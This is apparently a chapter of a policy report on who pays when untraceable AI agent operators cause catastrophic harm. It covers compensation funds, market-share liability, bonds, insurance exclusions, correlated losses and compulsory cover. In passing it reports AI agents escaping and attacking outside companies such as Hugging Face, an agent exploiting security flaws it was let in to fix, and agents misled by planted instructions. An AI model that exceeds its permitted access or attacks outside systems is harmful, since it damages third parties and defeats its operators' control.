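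A fund that can pay victims without tracing the operator still has reason to want the operator traced. Once the oil fund has paid victims, it takes over their rights against the shipowner. It has produced guidance to help states investigate spills when the owner or insurer is unknown, according to IOPC Funds' *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* describes member states' concern about ships carrying Russian oil, whose owners or insurers might not pay. If the number of such ships grows, the fund's honest contributors will have to cover more of their spills.

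### When the evidence identifies the model but not the operator

Courts have sometimes made defendants pay even though nobody could tell which of them had caused the injury. *Summers v. Tice* involved two hunters who had both been careless and were both in court. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court considered a much larger group of possible wrongdoers.

Judith Sindell blamed her tumour on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, and decades later Sindell could not find out which one had made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would owe a share of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved it could not have made the pills.

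*Sindell* is a serious challenge to the view that liability requires tracing. Over many claims, a company that sold a fifth of the pills would pay about a fifth of the damages, which is roughly the harm its own pills did. This would give it the right incentive to sell fewer pills, but too little incentive to make them safer. If it spent money on a safer pill, it would keep only a fifth of the resulting saving in damages, and its competitors would get the rest.

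Now suppose the hospitals' experts recognise the model from the agent's behaviour but cannot tell who ran it. The hospitals can sue the model's developer without relying on *Sindell*, because they know who that is, but they need *Sindell* to reach the operators.

If 100,000 operators were using the model and split a billion-dollar loss equally, each would owe $10,000, which even the software firm could pay. Spreading the loss this widely largely solves the problem of operators with few assets, but each operator would get only 1/100,000 of the benefit of its own care.

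A court is unlikely to go that far. All the companies in *Sindell* had allegedly sold the same dangerous drug, whereas most of the 100,000 operators would have done nothing wrong. The rule would usefully give operators a reason to keep good logs, because an operator could avoid paying by using them to prove that its agents were busy elsewhere. But the operator that caused the damage might never appear in court, particularly if it had downloaded the model.

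If the evidence narrowed the source to four developers' models, a court could divide the damages among those developers by market share. This would be fairer, because there would be only a few defendants and they could probably pay. But AI models differ far more than DES pills did, so a developer that had invested in safeguards would pay for the failures of one that hadn't. Nobody has reliable market-share figures for models that people can copy freely.

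### Naming somebody else or paying

Another approach is to make a company pay unless it identifies the party responsible. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) does this for defective products, including software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

If an unbranded phone charger burns down a flat, the tenant can ask the shop who is responsible for it. Under Article 8, the shop has one month to name the manufacturer, importer or another liable company established in the EU, or else its own supplier. If it cannot, the shop is liable. The same rule covers some online marketplaces. Shops therefore have a reason to keep records and avoid suppliers they may be unable to name.

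This rule results in tracing rather than replacing it, and the tracing leads to whoever made or supplied the product, not to whoever used it. But victims of a defective AI agent may not need to find the operator, because under Article 13 a developer's liability is not reduced when someone else also contributed to the damage. A patient injured by a malfunctioning agent could claim full compensation from the developer, even if an unknown operator had also been careless.

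The patient would still have to show that the agent was defective, but the court can presume a defect if one is likely and the evidence is too technical. A model that does what a criminal asks may not count as defective. The hospitals could not claim under the directive, which covers only harm to individuals.

If nobody is liable, or the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists, Article 8 lets EU member states compensate victims from existing or new schemes, preferably without using public money, but does not require them to.

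A legislature could give a company that hosts AI agents a month to name the customer behind a harmful agent or pay the damages itself. Britain already has a similar rule for speeding, under which the registered keeper of a car must normally say who was driving or face a penalty.

Suppose a hosting company has 10 million customers and expects an untraceable one to cause a billion-dollar loss once every ten years. A rule that made the company pay for losses caused by customers it can't name would cost it an average of $10 per customer per year. It would be willing to spend up to that much on identity checks if they removed the risk entirely. The rule would have to require the name of a verified person, because otherwise the company could comply by giving the name on a stolen credit card.

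The rule fails when the trail leads to a relay service with no money. It also fails when the operator runs a downloaded model on its own hardware, unless the law treats the site that distributed the model as the next party in the chain. That site may have served millions of anonymous downloads, and it could not identify the one that led to the attack.

### A deposit instead of a name

An operator could stay anonymous but post a bond, a deposit that victims could claim if its agent did harm. The operator would have a reason to be careful, because it would lose the deposit even if nobody identified it. Victims would need to trace the harm to the agent but not to the operator.

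The difficulty is the size of the bond. *The Agent Economy* describes an economy in which agents do millions of tiny jobs a day, each worth a fraction of a cent. An agent that does a million jobs a day at $0.001 each takes in $1,000 a day. A $10,000 bond would cover ten days' work, which would probably satisfy its customers.

If that agent caused a billion-dollar catastrophe, its $10,000 bond would cover 0.001 per cent of the loss. If the loss were $100 billion, the bond would cover 0.00001 per cent. The bond would also give the operator little incentive to take precautions. Cutting the yearly chance of the billion-dollar catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent would be worth $5 million a year to society, but $50 a year to an operator that could lose only its bond.

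Requiring each operator to post a bond large enough to cover a catastrophe would be far too expensive. If 100,000 operators each had to deposit $1 billion, the total would be $100 trillion, most of the world's annual economic output. Nearly all of that money would sit unused, since very few of the agents would ever cause a catastrophe. Insurance avoids this by letting many operators rely on the same reserves, but an insurer would want to know something about those operators.

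*The Agent Economy* notes that a new agent has no money to deposit and suggests that agents stake their reputation instead. An agent that defaults would then find it harder to get work. This might deter an operator that has spent years building up a profitable agent, but it would not give the hospitals any money to restore their records.

Customers can insist on a bond, but the hospitals never agreed to deal with the agent. To protect strangers like them, the law would have to require hosting companies to demand a bond before running an agent. That requirement would again leave out operators that host their own agents.

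### Arresting the agent

Some agents may have no operator left to find. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then does harm, there is nobody to hold responsible.

One proposal borrows from maritime law. Shipowners can be far away or hide behind shell companies, so victims can bring a claim against the ship itself. A court can order the ship's arrest and, if the owner does not appear and satisfy the claim, have it sold to pay the victims. Similarly, a court could seize an AI agent's working capital or "arrest" its software.

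A ship makes good security because it can be worth tens of millions of dollars, is in only one place at a time and has to enter ports. An agent's software can be in a thousand places at once, and a copy of a freely available model has no resale value. The money in the agent's account is worth seizing, but an agent that earns just enough to pay for its servers may have only a few thousand dollars. A court would also need the cooperation of whoever holds the account, and would have to act before the agent moved the money.

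Arresting a ship also brings its owner forward, because owners usually want their ships back and offer security for the claim. The operator of a profitable agent might do the same if a court froze the agent's account, and this could lead victims to somebody who can pay more than the agent holds. It would not work on an operator who has died, or who faces a billion-dollar claim and would rather lose the agent.

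Arresting an ownerless agent could stop it from doing more harm, even if the arrest raised no money. But nobody would be left to deter by then, so any incentive to be careful would have to influence the owner before the agent is launched.

### What a levy can replace

The arrangements differ most in what they give the individual operator to lose.

| Arrangement | Who pays | What victims must identify | Operator's reward for taking care |
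|---|---|---|---|
| First-party insurance | Potential victims | Only the loss | None |
| Hit-and-run fund | All insured operators | That an agent did it and its operator was probably liable | Almost none |
| Oil-spill fund | Companies in the trade | That an agent did it | Almost none |
| Market-share liability | Developers or operators, by share | The group that includes the wrongdoer | A small fraction of the benefit |
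| Name-or-pay rule | Whoever cannot name the next party | One company in the chain | Substantial if the chain reaches the operator |
| Bond | The operator | The agent | Up to the size of the bond |
| Arrest | The agent's assets | The agent and its assets | Up to the value of those assets |

The first three could compensate many victims if they had enough money. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) uses existing schemes for vaccine injuries, nuclear accidents and environmental damage as models for compensating AI harm across borders. It identifies strict liability and pooled funds as principles worth copying, but notes that countries currently compete to develop AI more than they cooperate to govern it.

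A flat levy does little to make operators careful. Suppose that each of 100,000 operators has a one in a million chance per year of causing a billion-dollar loss. The expected harm is $100 million a year, so each operator pays an annual levy of $1,000. If one operator halves its risk, expected harm falls by $500 a year, but that operator's levy falls by only half a cent.

A levy on each use of a model would discourage people from running agents that are barely worth running. But the levy would be the same for safe and dangerous uses, and anonymous operators might avoid it altogether. If they did, identifiable operators would have a reason to become anonymous too.

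Making the developer liable works better when the developer also hosts the model, because it can then watch for dangerous behaviour and refuse customers who cause trouble. In the example, it could also offer each customer up to $500 a year off for taking the precaution. Victims would not need to trace the operator, but the developer would have to recognise its customers and check what they do. Upstream liability therefore moves the job of tracing to the company with the best records. If the developer instead added $1,000 to everybody's bill, it would be collecting a flat levy.

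### Open-weight models

None of this works once an operator has downloaded a model and the developer has lost control of it. Liability could still lead the developer to take more care before release, or to withhold the model. Withholding it might be right if the model is very dangerous, but for most models it would also deprive many harmless users of something useful because of what a few might do.

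European law is unlikely to fill the gap. The European Union directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. It covers open models that a company supplies commercially, and anyone who substantially modifies a model and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. But the person who removed a model's safeguards may be as hard to find as its operator.

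A fund could still compensate the victims if it collected money from somebody else. The states that created the oil fund charged companies that receive oil, because they thought the shipping industry should not bear the whole cost of spills. Governments could similarly charge the companies that sell AI chips or rent out computing power. These companies profit from AI agents and are few, rich and well known. The operator of a downloaded model would contribute a little when it bought or rented hardware, but it would contribute the same amount whether it supervised its agent closely or told the agent to hack hospitals.

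## Does anonymity keep insurers from covering AI catastrophes?

Operators have to give their names to apply for liability insurance, so one that hides from its victims will usually never apply. Because insurers know who their applicants are, anonymity can obstruct this insurance only indirectly, for instance by hiding other people who share the blame or by distorting the records insurers use to estimate risk.

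### What a liability insurer does

Suppose the software firm applies for liability insurance before its agent has any contact with a hospital. The insurer first establishes who its customer is, because a policy has to state whose liabilities it covers. But victims don't need to know who the customer is. If a hobbyist's agent carried only a policy number, the people it harmed could claim from his insurer without learning his name. Crash victims in the European Union can already claim directly from the other driver's insurer.

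Next, the insurer assesses the firm's safeguards. It might ask whether the agent can access customers' passwords, or it might have someone test the agent. Insurers often base AI policies on simulations of how likely the system is to make errors, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. The insurer needs the operator's cooperation for this, as well as its name.

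The insurer then estimates how often the firm will cause harm and how much each accident will cost. Records of other companies' accidents help, even without names. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recommends a database of AI incidents modelled on an American aviation scheme that removes identifying details from pilots' reports. But the insurer can't calculate an accident rate from a count of accidents without also knowing how many agents were running.

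Hidden operators can make these estimates too low, because a liability insurer pays only when victims find its customer. If victims find one operator in five, insurers pay for about a fifth of the harm, and liability cover is cheap. A law requiring agents to carry identifiers could then multiply claims by five, even if the number of accidents stayed the same. Insurers could raise their prices at the next renewal, but under many policies they would still have to pay for earlier accidents that victims could only now trace to an operator.

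When a firm files a claim, its insurer checks that the firm's agent did the damage and that the policy covers it. Some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A firm that switched to a newer model without telling its insurer might have no cover. In such a dispute, the insurer already knows who the operator is, but it needs a reliable log of which model was running.

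After paying the hospitals, the insurer can pursue others at fault, such as a stranger who planted malicious instructions that misled the agent, if it can find them.

Even a known and wealthy defendant may not owe the insurer much. Allen reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. An insurer that takes over the firm's rights ordinarily takes over such limits too. If the firm had paid its provider $60,000 over those 12 months under similar terms, its insurer could recover no more than that under the contract. The hospitals never signed the contract, so the limit should not bind them or their insurers.

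The insurer must also add up what it would owe if one event struck many of its customers at once, so it needs to know which model each customer's agents use. Customers may not know this themselves, since they often buy software from a company that rents its model from another company. An identifier for the model would be more useful here than one for the operator.

### A premium, with and without correlated losses

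In a hypothetical example, an insurer sells 10,000 firms a policy with a $1 million limit. Each firm has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a loss that uses up the whole limit. The expected cost of claims is therefore $10,000 per policy per year, and administration adds $3,000.

The insurer also needs capital to survive bad years. If the firms' accidents are independent, it expects 100 claims a year, costing $100 million. In the worst year out of 200, the standard European regulators use, it would face about 127 claims, so it needs roughly $27 million beyond the expected cost. If investors want a return of 10 per cent a year on that capital, each policy has to contribute another $270.

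Now suppose that every firm's agent runs on the same model, and that only a fault in that model can cause a loss. Each firm still has a 1 per cent chance of a claim, but in 99 years out of 100 nobody claims, and in the remaining year all 10,000 firms claim and the insurer owes $10 billion. The insurer now needs $9.9 billion beyond the expected cost, and a 10 per cent return on that sum is $99,000 per policy.

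| Part of the premium | Independent losses | Fully correlated losses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Administration | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Return on capital | $270 | $99,000 |
| Premium | $13,270 | $112,000 |

Few firms would pay $112,000 a year for $1 million of cover against a 1 per cent risk. The table exaggerates the problem, because a global insurer can use the same capital to back policies against hurricanes, which are unlikely to strike in the same year that the faulty model causes losses. Real losses would also be only partly correlated.

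Partial correlation is still expensive to insure. Suppose nine tenths of each firm's risk comes from independent accidents and the model's fault occurs only once in 1,000 years. An insurer that wants to be able to pay everybody still needs about $9.9 billion beyond expected claims. The one-in-200 standard would not require it to hold that much, because the event is too rare to count. The insurer could sell policies for a little over $13,000, but it would go bankrupt if the model failed.

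In the same example, suppose the insurer normally recovers a fifth of what it pays from other parties at fault, so its expected cost is $8,000 per policy. If anonymity made all those parties untraceable, the expected cost would rise to $10,000. That $2,000 increase is about a fiftieth of what full correlation adds.

Ignorance about firms' safeguards can do more damage than anonymity. Suppose that half the firms are careful and have a 0.5 per cent chance of a $1 million claim, while the others have a 1.5 per cent chance. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge every firm $10,000 for expected claims, twice what it costs to cover a careful firm. If the careful firms leave, the price for the rest rises to $15,000. Economists call this adverse selection, and it can happen even when the insurer knows every customer's name.

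### What insurers have excluded

Most American business insurers use standard policy wordings written by the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. Since January 2026, Verisk has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the broadest version removes liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Two narrower versions remove parts of that cover.

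Verisk's definition of generative AI includes any system that learns from data and can create content or responses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. An agent built on a language model fits this definition.

The most widely quoted measure of the exclusions' spread is a count of 2,369, which Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, attributes to Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance. Its review found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in state filings up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. These are state-level records, so an insurer that filed one form in 40 states could account for 40 of them. Bloomberg Law describes all 2,369 as exclusions from general liability policies, but Rosanes says the review included several other kinds of business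 insurance. Allen counts more than 60 insurers that have filed for exclusions.

A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but does not require it to. AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes requests to state regulators for such exclusions by three large insurers, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had no plans to use the exclusions, and a spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that the company adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. The filings are therefore good evidence that insurers want the option to exclude these risks, but a poor guide to how many businesses have lost cover.

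WR Berkley's own wording is much broader than Verisk's, excluding any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Allen objects that a claimant could deprive a defendant of its insurance just by mentioning AI in the complaint, even if AI had caused no harm. Most claimants would be unwise to do this, since the insurance may be the only money available to pay them.

As the sources describe them, none of these exclusions depends on whether anyone can identify the operator. They apply even to a well-known company with perfect records. If insurers were mainly worried about anonymity, they would presumably have excluded only agents without a registered operator.

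The exclusions can make tracing an agent to its operator hurt victims' chances of being paid. Suppose the damage to the hospitals' records leads to a patient's death, and her family proves that the firm's agent caused it. That proof helps make the firm liable, but if the firm's policy contains Verisk's broadest exclusion, the insurer can also use it to refuse to pay. Without separate AI cover, the firm would have only its own $2 million to pay claims.

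Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions at Verisk, told Insurance Journal that without them insurers might "walk away from the risk". This is a reasonable defence when the customer is a bakery that occasionally uses a chatbot, because the bakery keeps its cover for fires and falls, but it is not much help to a company whose only product is an AI agent.

### How much cover insurers sell

According to AI Central, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. Allen quotes him as saying they can't afford an AI provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". At $1 million each, 10,000 losses would cost $10 billion, at least 20 times the single loss Kalinich thought insurers could bear.

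Policies written specifically for AI have much lower limits. Hindustan Times reports that Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers), offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. Allen gives the same limit for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and $25 million for Armilla, another specialist. A $50 million policy would cover 5 per cent of a loss that just met California's threshold for a catastrophe.

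The largest developers can buy somewhat more cover. Allen cites a Financial Times report from October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. He also reports that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds.

George Lewin-Smith, the head of the AI insurer Testudo, told The Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Trout had estimated that insurers could cover at most about $20 billion. That seems to be what the industry might assemble with a special effort, because OpenAI's reported cover is only 1.5 per cent of that amount.

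Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in the registration statement for its stock market flotation. According to National Law Review, the company said that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity or expertise to insure the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Companies have a reason to emphasize risks in such documents, since investors can sue over risks that they failed to disclose. But Anthropic also has an incentive to find cover, and its statement matches what brokers and insurers say.

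*Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, in Insurance Business, describes a scenario from a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in which a severe AI event causes about $100 billion in direct losses. The scenario is not a forecast. OpenAI's reported cover would pay 0.3 per cent of those losses. The underwriting company sells AI insurance, so it benefits from alarming scenarios, but even if its estimate were ten times too high, OpenAI's cover would pay only 3 per cent.

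Some in the industry oppose excluding AI. In October 2026 Nick Studer, who runs the insurance brokerage at Marsh, wrote to leading insurers that doing so would be a "backward step" and lead to more disputes. Marsh will advise clients to buy elsewhere if an insurer imposes AI exclusions, according to Hindustan Times. As the largest broker, Marsh may well be able to persuade some insurers to change their minds about ordinary policies. Studer also acknowledged in the letter that AI agents raise new problems that brokers, insurers and clients would have to work out together. He separately said that there was too little insurance capacity for the risks of the AI boom, though this was changing.

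### Missing data and unclear terms

Allen's report for CSIS uses a standard set of nine criteria, published by the insurance expert Baruch Berliner in 1982, for whether private insurers can cover a risk. In 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, applied them to generative AI and found that it failed three outright. Allen reports that two of these were that the largest possible loss is too big and that customers know far more about their own AI than insurers do. His summary gives the third as the frequency of losses, but his main text gives it as the average size of a loss. Estimating either one requires data that insurers lack.

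To show how unpredictable losses are, Allen compares the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada had to pay with Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. The comparison is unfair because the first case was about a chatbot's mistake and the second was about books used to train a model. Comparing a scratched bumper with the recall of a million vehicles would make car accidents look just as unpredictable. Allen has better evidence in a 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 participants in the London insurance market. The association found that their answers mostly reflected opinions rather than data, partly because insurers ask customers little about how they use AI.

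More accidents would supply more data, but it could go out of date quickly. Allen cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that attackers took more than two years to exploit a newly disclosed software flaw in 2018 and about ten hours in 2026. An insurer that relied on losses from even a few years ago would badly underestimate the danger. Gallagher Re also complained that the developers, which are well-known companies, restrict access to their most capable models, so underwriters can't judge what those models can do.

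Insurers can also fail to notice that AI was involved in a loss. The insurer Allianz Commercial reports that companies may record such losses as cyberattacks, crime or faulty products (summarised in IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk and are only the tip of the iceberg*, 2026). Based on current claims, AI would not be among the 20 biggest causes of loss for commercial insurers. Tracing would help here only by establishing that an agent did the harm.

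Insurance policies are often unclear about AI. RAND, an American think tank, said in a 2026 report quoted by Hindustan Times that AI losses don't fit neatly into existing kinds of insurance, which leaves room for disputes about coverage. Older policies typically don't mention AI. Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of the AI risk that insurers cover is "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes it. An insurer may therefore have promised to pay for thousands of AI losses without charging for them, and it can't easily work out how much one faulty model would cost it.

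Some experts think these problems are temporary. Allen cites the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who argued in May 2026 that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a separate market will develop, as it did for cyberattacks. They are probably right about ordinary losses. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that, from January 2027, the insurer Cowbell will sell policies to small American businesses that use AI agents. These policies will cover some losses from agents that exceed their authority, so a firm like the one in the hospital case may soon be able to insure against its smaller accidents. But better data and clearer wording would not make thousands of simultaneous losses independent of each other.

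### Would naming every operator help?

OpenAI and Anthropic are easy to identify, but they still can't buy enough insurance for a catastrophe, so identifying the operator is not sufficient to make insurers cover one. It may still be necessary, since insurers might need a named operator as well as independent losses, good data and a great deal of capital.

Cyber insurance is the best evidence that insurers can cover attacks without knowing who the attacker is. Munich Re estimates that the market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. Cyber policies pay for ransoms, lost business and repairs, even though ransomware victims often never learn who attacked them. These payments are mostly for the customer's own losses, so they are weaker evidence about liability insurance, where the insurer always knows whose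 conduct it is covering.

There is some evidence that anonymity does make AI losses harder to insure. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarises a study by Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen. He lists losses with unclear responsibility among the hardest to insure, alongside failures that affect many organisations at once and extreme events with little historical data. Identifying everyone involved would help when responsibility is unclear because nobody can find the operator, but not when a known developer and a known customer blame each other.

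Anonymity matters more among small operators. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes the rapid growth of OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun. OpenClaw had more than 260,000 "stars" (a kind of bookmark) on GitHub by March 2026. Insurers know nothing about most of the people who run agents with it, and a hobbyist who doesn't expect victims to find him has little reason to buy a policy. His victims or their insurers then pay for his accidents.

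Those insurers would like to know whom to sue, but a hobbyist could repay almost none of a billion-dollar loss. Tracing is much more valuable when the hidden party is rich, such as a large company that ran its agents through someone else's account. It could also prevent later losses if it let police arrest an operator who would otherwise attack more hospitals.

If every operator registered, insurers would gain better records and some extra recoveries. They still could not safely offer much more cover for a catastrophe, because the operators would depend on the same few models and insurers would have no more capital than before.

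### When the attacker's identity decides whether the insurer pays

Anonymity directly affects catastrophe cover in one way, by making war exclusions harder to apply. Insurers have long excluded acts of war because a war can destroy the property of huge numbers of customers at once. To apply the exclusion, they need to know who attacked.

In June 2017 malicious software called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. It disabled thousands of computers at the American drug company Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers. The United States and Britain later attributed the attack to the Russian military. Several insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike acts by governments.

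In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck, holding that the war exclusion did not apply to a cyberattack on a company not involved in any military conflict. The insurers lost because they had written the exclusion for conventional warfare, not because the attacker was anonymous. Allen recounts that the parties settled *Merck & Co. v. ACE American Insurance Co.* in January 2024, the day before the state's Supreme Court was to hear it.

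Insurers have since written exclusions for cyberattacks by states. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, required its members to include these exclusions in standalone cyber policies from March 2023 and to set out how they would determine which state was responsible. Under one widely used set of clauses, the first test is whether the government of the country where the damaged computers are located has blamed another state, so a US hospital's coverage can depend on a statement by the State Department.

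Suppose that AI agents running on a downloaded model wipe the records of 5,000 hospitals, and nobody can tell whether a foreign intelligence service or a teenager runs them. In the United States, an insurer generally has to prove that an exclusion applies. If the hospitals' policies exclude attacks by states, the insurer still has to pay unless it can prove that a state was responsible. Anonymity therefore helps the hospitals collect after the attack.

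However, anonymity makes insurance harder to sell before an attack. Insurers exclude attacks by states to avoid paying thousands of customers at once. An insurer that doubts it could prove who attacked has to hold nearly as much capital as it would without the exclusion. This is the best argument that anonymity restricts cover for catastrophes. Better tracing would let insurers offer more cover against attacks by criminals, but hospitals attacked by a state would then receive no payout.

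AI agents are likely to make attribution harder. Investigators have often treated a sophisticated attack as a sign that a government was involved, because few others could assemble the people to carry it out. Allen quotes William Altman of the cyber risk company CyberCube, who says that ransomware "used to require a team" and that paying the team limited how many attacks criminals could afford. If one person with enough agents can replace the team, an insurer can infer much less about who was behind an attack from its sophistication.

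An agent might also attack without its operator's approval. If a government laboratory's agents had escaped and broken into Hugging Face, as OpenAI's did, a court would have to decide whether that was an attack by the state or an accident that the policy should cover, even if it knew which laboratory ran them.

### Losses with no human attacker

Insurers began to face a version of this problem in August 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had attacked outside companies. Reuters reported that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were among the insurers reviewing the wording of their cyber policies to determine whether an autonomous system counts as an attacker and who is liable for what it does.

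Rosanes claims in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* that, for cover to apply, most current policies require an unauthorised human or malicious software deployed by one. If so, Hugging Face might have had no cover for the attack, even after learning exactly whose agents were responsible. Rosanes doesn't quote any policies, and QBE's head of cyber insurance told Reuters that QBE's policies still cover an AI-related event that leads to a conventional cyber incident. Hugging Face had not publicly disclosed any insurance claim, so we can't tell from its case who is right.

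The hospitals would probably have a fairly strong insurance claim. From their side, it looks like an ordinary intrusion, because somebody else's agent entered their systems with passwords it had no permission to use. A company harmed by its own agent may have more trouble. In an example from Reuters, a company lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws, and the agent exploits one of them and exposes sensitive data. There is no outside attacker, and the agent may have had permission to be there. Allen describes advice that security officers check how their policies define a "user", because a definition limited to employees and contractors might leave out an agent.

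Reuters reported that insurers were mostly clarifying how existing policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions. But a Verisk executive said some were discussing exclusions for events in which one model contributes to losses at many organisations. Others might not treat a costly decision by an agent that had worked as designed as a cyber loss. Verisk is also considering optional exclusions for AI agents in its standard liability wordings. If insurers adopt them, a small operator could be uninsured when the hospitals sue, even if it had registered its agent and kept excellent logs.

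## Would compulsory insurance or shared liability cover damage beyond one company's means?

A government could bar the software firm from running its agent until the firm can pay for more of the harm the agent might do. The firm would then have to raise money, buy insurance or leave the business before its agent could affect a hospital. Other proposals would let the firm keep running its agent and make richer companies pay for the damage it can't cover.

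### Minimum assets

A minimum asset rule bars anyone who owns less than a set amount from a risky activity. In his 2005 article, Shavell finds that such a rule can help because the people it keeps out would have taken the least care and been the most likely to take up the activity when it did more harm than good.

But the rule also keeps out some people whose activity is worthwhile despite their carelessness. Suppose the firm's agent saves its customers $20 million a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, so society gains $10 million a year on average. A rule requiring $1 billion in assets would prevent that gain by keeping the firm out.

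Shavell proves that the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the harm an operator could cause. An operator with $990 million has almost the right incentive to prevent a $1 billion accident, so excluding it would prevent very little harm and lose whatever good it does.

The rule does not make the remaining operators more careful. Regulators would also have to keep checking companies' funds, since a company could pass one check and then pay the money out to shareholders.

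Shavell assumed that care makes accidents less likely. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, adapted his model to care that makes accidents less severe, and found that banning judgment-proof people from the activity can be the best policy. Their finding is relevant to AI agents because many of the agents' safeguards, such as automatic shut-offs, work by limiting damage.

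### Why a poor operator won't insure unless it has to

Shavell gives the example of a person with $10,000 who has a 10 per cent chance of doing $50,000 of harm. Without insurance, he expects to lose $1,000. If he pays a fair $100 premium for $1,000 of cover, he can still lose his other $9,900, so his expected cost rises to $1,090.

Compulsory insurance makes an operator pay for more of the harm in advance. If the law requires the software firm to carry $50 million of cover for its 1 per cent annual risk, a fair premium is $500,000 a year. Without insurance, the firm would expect to lose only $20,000 a year.

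If the insurer can see that locking away the passwords halves the risk, it can cut the premium by $250,000. The precaution was worth $10,000 a year to the uninsured firm and is worth $5 million to society. Insurance therefore gives the firm about a twentieth of the proper incentive, which is 25 times what it had without insurance.

If the insurer can't tell careful firms from careless ones, the mandate slightly weakens the firm's incentive to take precautions. The firm pays the same premium whatever it does, and after paying it has only $1.5 million left to lose, so the precaution is now worth $7,500 to it. Shavell concludes that the best insurance requirement works better than the best asset requirement when insurers can observe care, but may do worse when they can't.

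A firm with $2 million might struggle to pay $500,000 a year. Shavell points out that companies, unlike most individuals, can borrow against their future profits, so a mandate need not close a business that is worth running. He also thinks these requirements tend to be undesirable where a company harms only its own customers, who can consider the danger before buying. The case for a mandate is therefore stronger when the harm falls on outsiders, such as the hospitals that had never heard of the firm.

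The scheme can pay out only as much cover as insurers will sell, which is now usually tens of millions of dollars. A law that requires more cover than anyone sells amounts to a ban. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) think insurers could offer businesses billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if they cooperate on data, standards and testing. Many of the contributors work for insurers or brokers, so they know insurance well, but their employers would profit from such a market.

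### Why a mandate needs a register

Compulsory insurance requires operators to be traceable both before and after an accident. Someone has to know who is running agents to check that they are insured, and victims have to be able to link the harm to a policy. If victims manage this only one time in five, a fair premium for the software firm drops to $100,000, and locking away the passwords saves it $50,000 a year instead of $250,000.

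Weil (2026) notes in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that nearly every American state requires car owners to carry liability insurance. States can enforce this through existing car registers, number plates and police stops. Even so, the Insurance Research Council, an industry body, estimated that about one in seven American drivers was uninsured in 2023. Its estimates for 2019 ranged from about 3 per cent in New Jersey to 29 per cent in Mississippi, although both states register cars.

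A register makes enforcement possible, but an authority still has to use it. Since 2011 Britain has penalised people who keep an uninsured car, even if they never drive it, unless they have declared it off the road. The authorities find them from the same records that the Motor Insurers' Bureau uses, without waiting for a crash.

AI agents have no equivalent of number plates, and an operator who downloads a model can run it without permission. Even if only one operator in seven went uninsured, which would be a remarkable success by the standards of car insurance, that might not be good enough for catastrophes, because a single uninsured operator could cause one. Operators who mean to do harm are also the least likely to register.

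A government could enforce compulsory insurance by forbidding companies that rent out models and computers to serve uninsured customers. This would cover the software firm but not somebody running a downloaded model at home.

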